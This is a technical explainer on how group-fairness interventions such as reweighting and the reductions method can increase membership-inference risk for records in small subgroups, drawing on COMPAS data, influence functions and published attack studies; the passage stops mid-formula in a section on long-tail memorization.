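# How fairness interventions can raise the privacy risk of individual training records

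## Group fairness, influence and membership inference

Group fairness in machine learning is the requirement that a model treat demographic groups alike by some statistical measure, such as how often it makes errors for each group. Fairness interventions are changes to a model's data, training or outputs that aim to reduce differences in its behaviour between groups. An intervention can also change how heavily the model depends on particular training records. This can affect privacy because outsiders can sometimes work out from a model's answers whose records were used to train it.

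Criminal risk scoring raises both concerns. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

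Researchers have since trained their own models on COMPAS records. Chang and Shokri (2020) used 4,302 of these records in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*. They point out that being in such training data is itself sensitive, since it shows that the person once committed a crime (strictly, in Broward County, that the person was arrested). The Broward records are public, but a model that revealed the names in sealed or juvenile files would do real harm. Chang and Shokri found that correcting the difference in error rates can expose the people the correction should help, though later studies disagree about how often.

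### Fairness definitions and interventions

The usual definitions of group fairness use only three facts about each person: a protected attribute G, such as race; a true label Y, such as whether the person reoffended; and the model's prediction Ŷ. A subgroup is the set of records that share both a protected attribute and a true label, so two races and two outcomes make four subgroups. In ProPublica's count, the largest subgroup is the 1,901 Black defendants who reoffended, and the smallest is the 966 white defendants who reoffended.

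Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, the requirement that false positive and false negative rates be the same in every group. Chang and Shokri relax it with a tolerance δ. For each label y and every pair of groups g and g′,

|Pr[Ŷ ≠ y | G = g, Y = y] − Pr[Ŷ ≠ y | G = g′, Y = y]| ≤ δ.

The largest of these differences is the fairness gap. For the COMPAS scores it is 44.85% minus 23.45%, or 0.214, so the scores would pass only with a tolerance of at least that size. Each probability in the formula is the error rate within a single subgroup, so a subgroup of fifty records counts as much as one of fifty thousand. To close the gap, a model must do better on the subgroup with the higher error rate or worse on the one with the lower rate.

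Equal opportunity applies the same idea only to people whose true outcome is the favourable one, which the formula codes as Y = 1:

|Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = 1] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = g′, Y = 1]| ≤ δ.

Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, illustrate this fairness condition with a lender. Men and women who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one. The condition does not apply to applicants who would default.

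Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, leaves the true outcome out altogether:

|Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = g] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G = g′]| ≤ δ.

COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 58.8% of the Black defendants and 34.8% of the white ones, a gap of 0.24. Hardt and colleagues thought that requiring equal rates was a poor definition of fairness. A lender could meet the requirement by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages matched. The requirement can also rule out a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always permits. In Broward County, 51.4% of the Black defendants and 39.4% of the white ones had a new arrest, so even a perfect predictor would have left a gap of 0.12.

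Interventions differ in the stage at which they act, and Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested methods for every stage:

- Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving each record a weight that depends on its group and label.
- In-processing builds the fairness condition into the training itself.
- Post-processing keeps the trained model and adjusts its outputs, for example with a different decision threshold for each group.

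### Influence and memorization

A model's dependence on a single record has an exact definition. Train many models on a dataset S, train many more on S with record i left out, and compare how often the two sets of models give the right answer on some input. The difference is the influence of record i on that input. Memorization is the special case in which the input is record i itself. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what he believed to be its first formal definition. For a training algorithm A and a record with features xᵢ and label yᵢ,

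mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without i],

where h is the resulting model and the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights of a neural network. Say that 95 of 100 models predict a defendant's outcome correctly when his record is in the training data and 15 of 100 do when it is missing. The memorization of that record is 0.80. A defendant who resembles hundreds of others would score near zero, because the models would get him right anyway. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized above some fixed value such as 0.5. He also shows that average memorization equals, in expectation, the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training records and its accuracy on new ones.

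Leaving out every record in turn would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 records, even for a rough estimate. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training between 2,000 and 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data, so that every record was present for many models and absent for many others. Chang and Shokri use a slightly different measure, the change in the model's loss, which is a numerical penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. This measure also detects when a record makes the model more confident without changing its answer.

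### The membership inference game

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Researchers define it as a game between an attacker and a challenger who trains the model. Chang and Shokri use the following version.

1. The attacker chooses a record z and gives it to the challenger.
2. The challenger draws a training set at random from the population and tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger overwrites a random record in the set with z. On tails, the set stays as it is.
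3. The challenger trains a model on the set and lets the attacker observe its outputs.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell, and wins if the guess is right.

The privacy risk of z is the probability that the best possible attacker wins. Because the coin is fair, this probability equals the attack's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that the attacker identifies correctly. It is 0.5 when the attacker does no better than guessing and 1 when the attacker is always right. The privacy risk of a subgroup is the mean risk of its records. The privacy cost of fairness is the risk under the fair model minus the risk under an unconstrained model, which is trained without a fairness constraint.

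Small changes to the rules alter what the game measures. In *SoK*, a survey of such games, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out that drawing a record at random measures the average person's risk, while letting the attacker choose the record measures the worst case, including outliers. Nobody can run the best possible attack, so every published figure comes from a particular attack, and a better one may reveal a higher risk.

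### The loss threshold and the likelihood ratio

The simplest attack exploits the way training lowers the loss on training records. If a model gives probability p to a record's true label, the usual loss is −log p, so a probability of 0.98 means a loss of 0.02 and a probability of 0.60 means a loss of 0.51. The attacker picks a threshold, perhaps 0.1, and classifies every record with a lower loss as a member. This works best on models that fit their training data much better than new data, and *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) identifies such overfitting as a sufficient condition for vulnerability to membership inference.

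However, some records are easy and get a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested the loss-threshold attack on an image classifier with about 92% accuracy on new images. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is the strongest evidence of membership under this attack, it was correct 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which the attack labels non-members, it was correct every time. An attacker could use it to show that someone was absent from the data, but attackers seldom want to know that.

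Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, judges each record against its own history. The attacker trains a large number of shadow models, which imitate the target model on similar data, and includes the record in question in half of them. For each shadow model the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the record's true label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a bell curve. This yields one curve for models that saw the record and another for models that did not. The attacker then queries the target model, takes its value on the same scale, and computes

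Λ = (density of the value under the "in" curve) / (density of the value under the "out" curve).

A ratio Λ well above 1 suggests membership. Suppose the target model gives a record's true label a probability of 92%, or about 2.5 on the converted scale, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1. For an unusual record, the "in" models might average 3 and the "out" models 0, which gives a Λ of about 20. For an easy record with averages of 3.2 and 3.0, the same 92% gives a Λ of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. The loss threshold would classify both records the same way because the target model gives them the same probability. LiRA compares models trained with and without the record, which is also how memorization is defined, so the two curves tend to lie further apart the more a model memorizes the record.

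The attack takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their datasets. A variant that needs less computation trains only models without the record and tests whether the target model is unusually confident by comparison. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes LiRA as the attack that researchers widely regard as the strongest at very low false positive rates, among those that need only a model's outputs.

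### Two ways to score an attack

Chang and Shokri, like Suleymanov and colleagues, report privacy risk as balanced accuracy. Carlini and colleagues argue for reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate instead. This is the share of members that an attacker identifies while wrongly labeling only, say, 0.1% of non-members as members. The two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite order. Suppose an attacker tests two hypothetical models, each on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Model 1 has memorized twenty records so thoroughly that the attacker is certain they are members, but it leaks nothing about the rest, so the attacker has to guess. Model 2 leaks a little about every record. Model 2 can then have the higher balanced accuracy, while model 1 has the higher true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

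| | Members identified | Non-members wrongly accused | Balanced accuracy | Members identified with one wrong accusation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 510 | 500 | 0.505 | 21 (2.1%) |
| Model 2 | 600 | 400 | 0.600 | 1 (0.1%) |

Model 2 is more dangerous by balanced accuracy, but an attacker can identify almost none of its members with confidence, whereas twenty of Model 1's members are completely exposed. The ranking of real attacks can also reverse depending on the measure. On one image classifier, Carlini and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 59.4% for the loss threshold and 53.5% for an older attack that concentrates on outliers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold found 0.0% of the members and the older attack found 2.2%. LiRA led on both measures, with 63.8% and 8.4%.

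The choice of privacy metric matters for fairness interventions because their effects may fall on a few dozen records in one subgroup, which would barely change an average over all records. The generalization gap is also an unreliable measure of this risk. Carlini and colleagues found models with identical gaps where one was 100 times as vulnerable as another at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

### Other attacks, and a guarantee against them

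In membership inference, the attacker already has the whole record and learns only whether it was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a record and infers a missing attribute. For example, an employer who knows an applicant's age, sex and race might use the model to infer the number of prior offences. Record reconstruction recovers the contents of a training record, and the attacker's starting knowledge varies widely. In the strictest version, the attacker knows every training record except one and has to reconstruct the missing one. In a more realistic version, the attacker can only query the model and recovers whichever records it can.

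Salem and colleagues explain that any successful attribute inference attack yields a membership inference attack with the same advantage over guessing. A low privacy risk does not rule out reconstruction, because a model can resist membership inference in the average case and still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows the rest of the training set.

Differential privacy limits in advance what an attacker can learn about any one record. Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. A randomized algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

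Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. The δ here is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the tolerance in equalized odds. When δ is zero, a bound quoted by Salem and colleagues implies that no attacker can tell D from D′ with a balanced accuracy above e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 0.525 for ε = 0.1 and 0.73 for ε = 1, but for ε = 8 it is 0.9997, which is almost no limit. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by adding noise during training, which reduces accuracy to some extent. The bound is the same for every record in every subgroup, but the actual risk can differ between subgroups within that bound.

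## Why records in small subgroups carry more influence

Even a model trained without fairness constraints depends more on some training records than on others, and records from small subgroups tend to be among those it depends on most. Part of the reason is that when a model learns about a group from only 20 people, each person supplies a twentieth of the evidence. Fairness interventions can reduce or increase this imbalance, and an approximation from statistics helps to show which.

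### What removing one record does to a model

Training normally finds the parameters θ, such as the coefficients of a regression or the weights of a neural network, that minimize the average loss over n records. Influence functions, which statisticians developed mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, estimate a record's influence on θ without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning models. The estimate comes from giving record i a small extra weight ε in the loss and calculating how far the minimizing θ moves.

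1. At the trained parameters θ̂, the average loss R is at its minimum, so its gradient (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero: ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Add ε times the loss of record i, written ℓᵢ. The new minimum lies at θ̂ + Δ, where ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small ε, the first term is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves upward around the minimum. The second term is about ε∇ℓᵢ(θ̂). Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).
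4. Record i has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n.

The parameters therefore shift by

θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂),

where θ̂₋ᵢ are the parameters of the model trained without record i. The gradient is large when the model fits the record badly. The inverse of H is large in directions where the other records vary little, because moving the parameters that way barely raises their loss. The simplest case is a mean, which minimizes the loss ½(θ − x)². Its curvature is 1 and its gradient is θ̂ − xᵢ, so removing one of 1,000 records moves the mean by about a thousandth of the distance between the mean and that record.

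The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, or shaped like a single bowl. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients meets these conditions, but neural networks do not. Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining on images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished converging, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential records, after a correction for the lack of convexity.

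Membership inference depends on what happens to the model's output on the record itself. Suleymanov and colleagues take the model's raw score s, such as the log-odds in logistic regression, and define the membership signal as the score with the record in the training data minus the score without it. By the formula above,

signalᵢ ≈ −(1/n) ∇s(xᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

They print the formula without the minus sign, which makes no difference to the size of the signal.

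### The effect of subgroup size

The factor 1/n is the same for every record, so subgroup size has to enter through the curvature. With two groups of n₀ and n₁ records, the Hessian is a weighted average of the groups' own Hessians:

H = (n₀/n) H₀ + (n₁/n) H₁.

Suppose that a record from group g affects only parameters that no other group affects. The relevant part of H is then (n_g/n)H_g, and its inverse is (n/n_g)H_g⁻¹. The n cancels, which leaves

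|signalᵢ| ≈ (1/n_g) |∇s(xᵢ)ᵀ H_g⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)|.

The same argument applies to a demographic group or to a subgroup with a single label. For example, if a decision tree puts 20 of 1,000 people in a leaf of their own, its prediction for them is an average over 20 records, and each record has a weight of 0.05. If the other 980 people share a leaf, each of their records has a weight of about 0.001, which is 49 times smaller.

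Koh and Liang produced a similar imbalance in a logistic regression trained on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of those errors, each of the four remaining training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. One of the 127 features marked a patient as a child, so only those four directly affected its coefficient.

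Suleymanov and colleagues give three conditions and consider any one of them sufficient for the 1/n_g result: the groups occupy different regions of feature space, the model has parameters that specialize in one group, or the decision boundary near a group depends mainly on that group's records. They consider these conditions realistic for tabular data, where race or sex often correlates with other features. However, different regions are enough only if the model is flexible enough to treat them separately, as a deep tree or a large network can. A model that predicts one mean for everybody gives each record a weight of 1/n, however far apart the groups lie. When groups overlap, majority records help determine the predictions for their minority neighbours, so each minority record matters less than 1/n_g suggests.

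Linear regression has an exact measure that covers the cases in between. The leverage of a record is hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, where X is the table of everyone's features, and it is high for people with unusual features. If each group has its own mean, the leverage of a record is exactly 1/n_g, and if all share one mean it is 1/n. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use the classical identity

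eᵢ = (1 − hᵢ) e₋ᵢ,

where eᵢ is the model's error on the record after training on it and e₋ᵢ is the error after training without it. To a first approximation, removing the record raises its squared error by 2eᵢ²hᵢ. A record is therefore most exposed when it is both unusual and hard to predict.

The exact formula also shows that the first-order estimate is less accurate for smaller groups, which makes it least reliable for the records that matter most here. For a group of 20 with its own mean, the estimate is about 7% too low. For a group of two, it is only a third of the true change. For a group of one, the model reproduces the record perfectly, so the error eᵢ and the estimated influence are both zero, even though the model has completely memorized the record.

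Dorseuil and colleagues tested the idea on eight combinations of data and model, using LiRA with 200 shadow models to find the most vulnerable records. For neural networks, they computed leverage from the last layer only. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the 5% of records that their method scored highest included 63% of the most vulnerable 1%, compared with 54% when they ranked records by loss alone. Their score did better than loss in seven of the eight cases. In the two cases where they tried it, computing influence over the whole network took longer and found fewer vulnerable records, so the formula seems to work better for simple models than for deep ones.

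### From influence to attack success

A record with 49 times the influence is less than 49 times as easy to detect, because the attacker has to distinguish that influence from noise. The model's output on a record also varies with which other records are in the training set, and this variation is larger for small groups.

*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how class size affects membership inference attacks on a simple classifier that compares each record with the average of each class. If a class has S training examples, adding a record changes the model's score for that record by an amount proportional to 1/S, while the random variation in the score is proportional to 1/√S. The attack depends on the ratio of the two, so its advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate,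 at a fixed false positive rate) is roughly proportional to 1/√S. If the same rule held for demographic groups, an attacker would have about seven times the advantage against a group of 20 as against a group of 980.

They then attacked image classifiers they had built by training a new final layer on an existing network. At the higher false positive rates, the advantage fell with an exponent of about −0.5, as the theory predicts. However, averages and quantiles hid a slower decline for the most exposed image in a set of tissue images with two classes. Its exponent was only −0.27, compared with −0.48 to −0.57 for several quantiles of vulnerability, so four times as much data would reduce the attacker's advantage by only 31%. Networks trained from scratch were more vulnerable than the fitted rule predicted, and Tobaben and colleagues warn that the rule may not apply at all to large ones.

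### Unequal risk in unconstrained models

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how much privacy risk differs between groups without a fairness intervention. They first generated data with two groups. One always had 2,500 training records, while the other had 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 and was designed to be harder to classify. For each size, they trained 200 logistic regressions and 200 copies each of two small neural networks, with 8 and 32 neurons. The attacker used 30 shadow models and a separate attack classifier for each group.

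All the models were close to 100% accurate on new data, yet the attack worked better on the second group, and the difference grew as that group had fewer records. For the neural networks, the difference was statistically significant at every size, even when the two groups were equal, which suggests that records in a group that is harder to learn are also at somewhat greater risk. For logistic regression, the difference was clear only when the second group had 100 records.

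Kulynych and colleagues repeated the test on two real datasets. Adult contains American census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other dataset is a sample of Texas hospital records from 2013, and the task is to predict whether a patient's charges are above the median. They trained each of 200 models on a random half of the data and classified a record as part of the training data if its loss was below the average training loss for its group. The table gives the results for the 32-neuron network, with their measure converted to privacy risk.

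| Dataset | Racial group | Records in dataset | Accuracy on new records | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | White | 38,903 | 83.4% | 0.505 |
| Adult | Black | 4,228 | 90.4% | 0.504 |
| Adult | Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,303 | 81.7% | 0.529 |
| Adult | Native American | 435 | 90.3% | 0.506 |
| Adult | Other | 353 | 88.8% | 0.516 |
| Texas | Code 4 | 31,514 | 86.4% | 0.530 |
| Texas | Code 5 | 10,883 | 87.1% | 0.534 |
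| Texas | Code 3 | 6,451 | 85.0% | 0.542 |
| Texas | Code 2 | 1,019 | 86.4% | 0.554 |
| Texas | Code 1 | 133 | 87.0% | 0.543 |

In the Texas data, the risk rises steadily as groups shrink from 31,514 records to 1,019, then drops for the smallest group, where the estimates varied widely between models. Size explains less in Adult. The Asian or Pacific Islander group is three times the size of the Native American group but more exposed. It also has the lowest accuracy of the five groups, which fits the finding that exposure depends on error as well as rarity. Suleymanov and colleagues also found smaller subgroups more exposed in their 2026 audit.

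The type of model mattered too. For ordinary logistic regression, Kulynych and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in either dataset. This fits the 1/n_g argument, since a logistic regression shares almost all its coefficients between groups, whereas a network has more capacity to fit each group separately. The risks in the table are all low, but the attack was simple.

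Some attacks exaggerate the risk for small groups. One popular method picks, for each group, the loss threshold that best separates members from non-members. With few records, some threshold will separate them fairly well by chance. Kulynych and colleagues tried this attack on models that did not depend on their training data, so the true privacy risk was 0.5, and it gave an estimate of about 0.52 for a subgroup of 50 records. Chang and Shokri used the same kind of attack, but Kulynych and colleagues think that paper's conclusions still hold because it compares two models on the same subgroups, so the error should cancel out. The figures in the table come from an attack that showed no such bias.

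### What reweighting does

Reweighting is one of the simplest fairness interventions and the easiest to analyse. It multiplies the loss of each record by a weight wᵢ, usually larger for underrepresented subgroups, and the model then minimizes the weighted average. The derivation goes through as before, except that the weights now appear in two places:

θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ (wᵢ/n) H_w⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂), where H_w = (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ ∇²ℓⱼ(θ̂).

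A larger weight increases a record's gradient, which moves the parameters, but it also increases the curvature of the loss, which limits how far they move. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that the net effect on the record's influence depends on the balance between the two.

If a group has its own parameters and all its records get the same weight w, the relevant curvature is w(n_g/n)H_g. Each record's weight cancels the w in the curvature, so influence stays at 1/n_g. In the decision tree, counting each of the 20 people in the small leaf 25 times doesn't change their average. The weights cancel only if they are uniform within the group, and reweighting methods often use different weights for different labels. Suppose 4 of the 20 people repaid a loan and 16 defaulted, and the intervention makes the two labels count equally. Each person who repaid now has a weight of 0.125 in the leaf's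 average instead of 0.05, and each who defaulted has a weight of about 0.03.

If the groups share their parameters, the weight does not cancel. In a mean of 1,000 records, 20 of them from the minority, each record contributes 0.001 when all records are weighted equally. When the two groups are weighted equally instead, the minority records share half the total, so each contributes 0.5/20 = 0.025, or 25 times as much. Each majority record contributes 0.5/980, or about 0.0005, which is about half as much as before. In the formula, the weights are 25 for minority records and about 0.51 for majority records. They average 1 across all records, so the curvature of the shared mean does not change and nothing offsets the larger weight.

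Copying records has the same effect. If a developer includes each of the 20 minority records 49 times to match the 980 majority records, each minority person accounts for 49 of 1,960 rows, which is again 0.025. New synthetic records can reduce each person's influence because they increase n_g without repeating anyone. Suleymanov and colleagues point out that this benefit shrinks if the synthetic records are of poor quality or closely resemble the real ones.

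### When a better fit lowers influence

Weighting the groups equally also partly limits a minority record's influence, because the mean then fits the minority better. Suppose every majority record has the value 0 and every minority record has the value 1. The ordinary mean is 0.02, so a minority record lies 0.98 away from it, and removing the record moves the mean by about 0.001. With equal weight per group, the mean is 0.5 and the distance is only 0.5. Removing a minority record, with the other weights held fixed, then moves the mean by about 0.0125. That is roughly 13 times as far as before, although the record's weight is 25 times as large.

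This effect can be stronger in classification. The gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label. If reweighting moves the decision boundary so that p rises from 0.60 to 0.95 for a typical minority record, its gradient shrinks by a factor of eight. With shared parameters and roughly constant curvature, a weight of 25 would still roughly triple the record's influence, but a weight of 4 would halve it. This calculation slightly underestimates the record's influence, because curvature falls as a model becomes more confident, and lower curvature raises influence. Suleymanov and colleagues think that wider margins, meaning greater distances between records and the decision boundary, are the main reason reweighting often reduced the risk for minority groups in their experiments.

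Strobel and Shokri state as a general rule that "group fair models have a higher privacy risk." They reason that equal performance may force a model to memorize the disadvantaged group's data, because that group has fewer records, more variation or a harder task. The influence formula supports this rule only under certain conditions. When groups share parameters, a record's influence rises if its weight grows by a larger factor than its gradient shrinks. When groups have separate parameters, a uniform weight has no direct effect, and influence falls if the model finds a pattern that predicts the group better.

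That improvement has to extend to people outside the training data, and a small training error doesn't show that it does. By the identity eᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)e₋ᵢ, the error eᵢ on a training record can be small for two reasons. The model might have predicted the record well even without training on it, in which case e₋ᵢ is small and there is little for an attacker to detect. Or the record's leverage hᵢ might be close to 1, in which case the model has simply fitted that one person.

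## When a fairness constraint leads to memorization

Most fairness constraints apply to a model's predictions on its training records, and these predictions can be the same whether the model has learned a general pattern or memorized exceptions. A model can therefore meet such a constraint by memorizing a few people's records. Whether it does so depends on how the training algorithm enforces the constraint and how much capacity the model has to memorize.

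### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, proposed the method that Chang and Shokri later used to train their fair models. The method turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training problems in which some records count more than others, so it works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights. It aims to minimize training errors while meeting the fairness constraint.

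For equalized odds, let r(g, y) be the share of a subgroup's training records that the model labels positive, and r(y) the share among all training records with label y. Each subgroup has to satisfy two inequalities, with a tolerance δ:

r(g, y) − r(y) ≤ δ and r(y) − r(g, y) ≤ δ.

The method gives each inequality k a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0, which acts as a price for violating it. If vₖ(h) is the left-hand side of inequality k for a model h, the Lagrangian adds these prices to the training error:

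L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σₖ λₖ (vₖ(h) − δ).

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. One chooses models to make L small. The other chooses multipliers, which can sum to at most B, to make L large by putting more weight on the constraints that the models violate. The algorithm plays the game in rounds.

1. Every inequality starts with a score θₖ of zero.
2. The algorithm turns the scores into multipliers, λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)). In the first round they are all equal, so the two multipliers for each subgroup cancel out and the round is ordinary training.
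3. It converts the multipliers into a weight for each record and trains a model on the weighted records.
4. It measures the new model's violations on the training sample and adds η(vₖ − δ) to each score, where η is a small step size. If one model after another violates the same inequality, its multiplier grows roughly exponentially, which is why the method is also called exponentiated gradient.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until neither player could gain more than a small amount by departing from its average choice so far.

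The result is a mixture of the models from all rounds, and the system picks one at random for each prediction. This requires storing every model, so for large networks *FIFA* (2022) recommends a simpler version that tries a grid of fixed multipliers and keeps a single model.

The weights in step 3 depend heavily on subgroup size. Suppose a lender trains on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 480 men and 20 women repaid. The model approves too few of those women, so a multiplier λ pushes their approval rate up. If no other multiplier is active, each of these women gets the weight

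1 + λ/0.02 − λ/0.5,

where 0.02 is their share of the training sample and 0.5 is the share of all borrowers who repaid. Each man who repaid gets 1 − λ/0.5. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 5.8 for the women and 0.8 for the men. With λ = 0.6, they are 29.8 for the women and −0.2 for the men. The algorithm handles a negative weight by reversing the label, so it now gives the model a small reward for refusing men who repaid.

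### Fairness on the training sample only

Suppose the unconstrained model approves 432 of the 480 men who repaid (90%) and 12 of the 20 women who repaid (60%). The model could close the gap by rejecting another 144 of these men or approving six more of these women. If it learns a general pattern among women who repay, new female applicants benefit too. If it memorizes the six women instead, the training gap still falls to zero, but the approval rate for new women who would repay stays at about 60%. The algorithm treats both outcomes the same because it measures violations only on the training sample.

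Agarwal and colleagues prove a fairness guarantee for new people, but it is weakest for the smallest subgroups. For most types of model, the possible extra violation shrinks with the square root of subgroup size, so the guarantee is about five times as loose for the 20 women as for the 480 men. The guarantee is also looser for more flexible models. In their experiments, with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets of about 8,000 to 60,000 records, the method usually reduced disparities on new data substantially, so it does not inevitably lead to memorization.

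In a harder test on synthetic data, Chang and Shokri trained small neural networks on 1,250 records, of which only about 25 belonged to the smallest subgroup. With the strictest constraint, the fairness gap fell from 0.373 to 0.001 on the training records, but only from 0.430 to 0.275 on new ones. Accuracy on the smallest subgroup's training records rose from 50.1% to 78.8%, which they attribute to memorization. But some of the learning generalized. With a looser tolerance of 0.1, overall accuracy on new records rose from 85.5% to 87.8%.

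*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on COMPAS records, with gender as the protected attribute. The paper compares ordinary training with three methods that add a fairness penalty to the loss. All four produced models that were less fair on new data than on their training data, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties made this gap slightly smaller than under ordinary training, while others made it up to twice as large.

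They also proved a bound that connects this failure to privacy. For statistical parity, the expected difference between the gap on new data and the gap on training data is at most

√( (n/2) · (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² · I ),

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes (the full version averages over them) and I is the mutual information between the model and its training records, a measure of how much the model depends on them. A model that is much fairer in training than in use must therefore depend on its training records to some extent, and membership inference exploits this kind of dependence. For two groups of 500, a difference of 0.30 requires at least 11 nats of information (a nat is about 1.4 bits). For groups of 20 and 980, the bound requires only 0.08 nats, so a model could look much fairer than it is while depending very little on the dataset as a whole. *Information-Theoretic Generalization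 for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion: statistical parity carries over to new people if the model adapts only to a limited extent to its sample and no group is vanishingly small.

### How much memorization would be enough

In *When Can Memorization Improve Fairness?*, Pepin and Selvan (2024) calculated how much memorization would satisfy each fairness definition without any other improvement. They imagined a classifier that is always right about a memorized part of the population and behaves like an ordinary model on the rest. The same calculation applies to a training sample.

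Suppose the ordinary model is right about a share a of one subgroup and a larger share b of the other group's records with the same label. Memorizing a share m of the first subgroup raises its accuracy to a + m(1 − a), which equals b when

m = (b − a)/(1 − a).

For the lender, a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, so m is 0.75, or 15 of the 20 women. This assumes the model memorizes a random selection of the women, nine of whom it would have approved anyway. If it memorizes only women it would have refused, six women, or 0.6% of the training sample, are enough. Pepin and Selvan call this fairness requirement equal opportunity but apply it to every label, so with two labels it is the same as equalized odds.

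Statistical parity depends on predictions rather than errors, so it matters which labels the model memorizes. If a lender approves 40% of women and 60% of men, memorizing a third of the women closes the gap if everyone in that third repaid. The approval rate for women becomes (2/3 × 40%) + (1/3 × 100%) = 60%. Memorizing women who defaulted would widen the gap.

With three or more labels, equalized odds also requires that the groups receive each wrong label equally often. Memorizing a random part of a subgroup reduces all its errors in the same proportion but does not change which mistakes the model tends to make. Pepin and Selvan conclude that memorization alone can fully equalize these error rates only in very specific situations.

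They call such solutions "gaming the metric" because a few members of a group get perfect predictions while the rest see no improvement. Their calculations show that these solutions exist but not that training finds them, so they cite Chang and Shokri's experiments as evidence that it does.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman gives one reason why good learning algorithms memorize even without a fairness constraint. He models data as a mixture of many types of case, such as bird species photographed from different angles. A few types are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so some types appear only once in the training data. If nothing else in the data predicts the label of such a record, the model has to memorize the label to get it right.

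Memorizing such a record is useful only if similar cases turn up later. In a dataset of n records, a type with a frequency of about 1/n is likely to recur among the next n cases, while a much rarer type is not. The algorithm cannot tell which it is looking at from a single example, so the best policy is to memorize both. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off records the model gets wrong),

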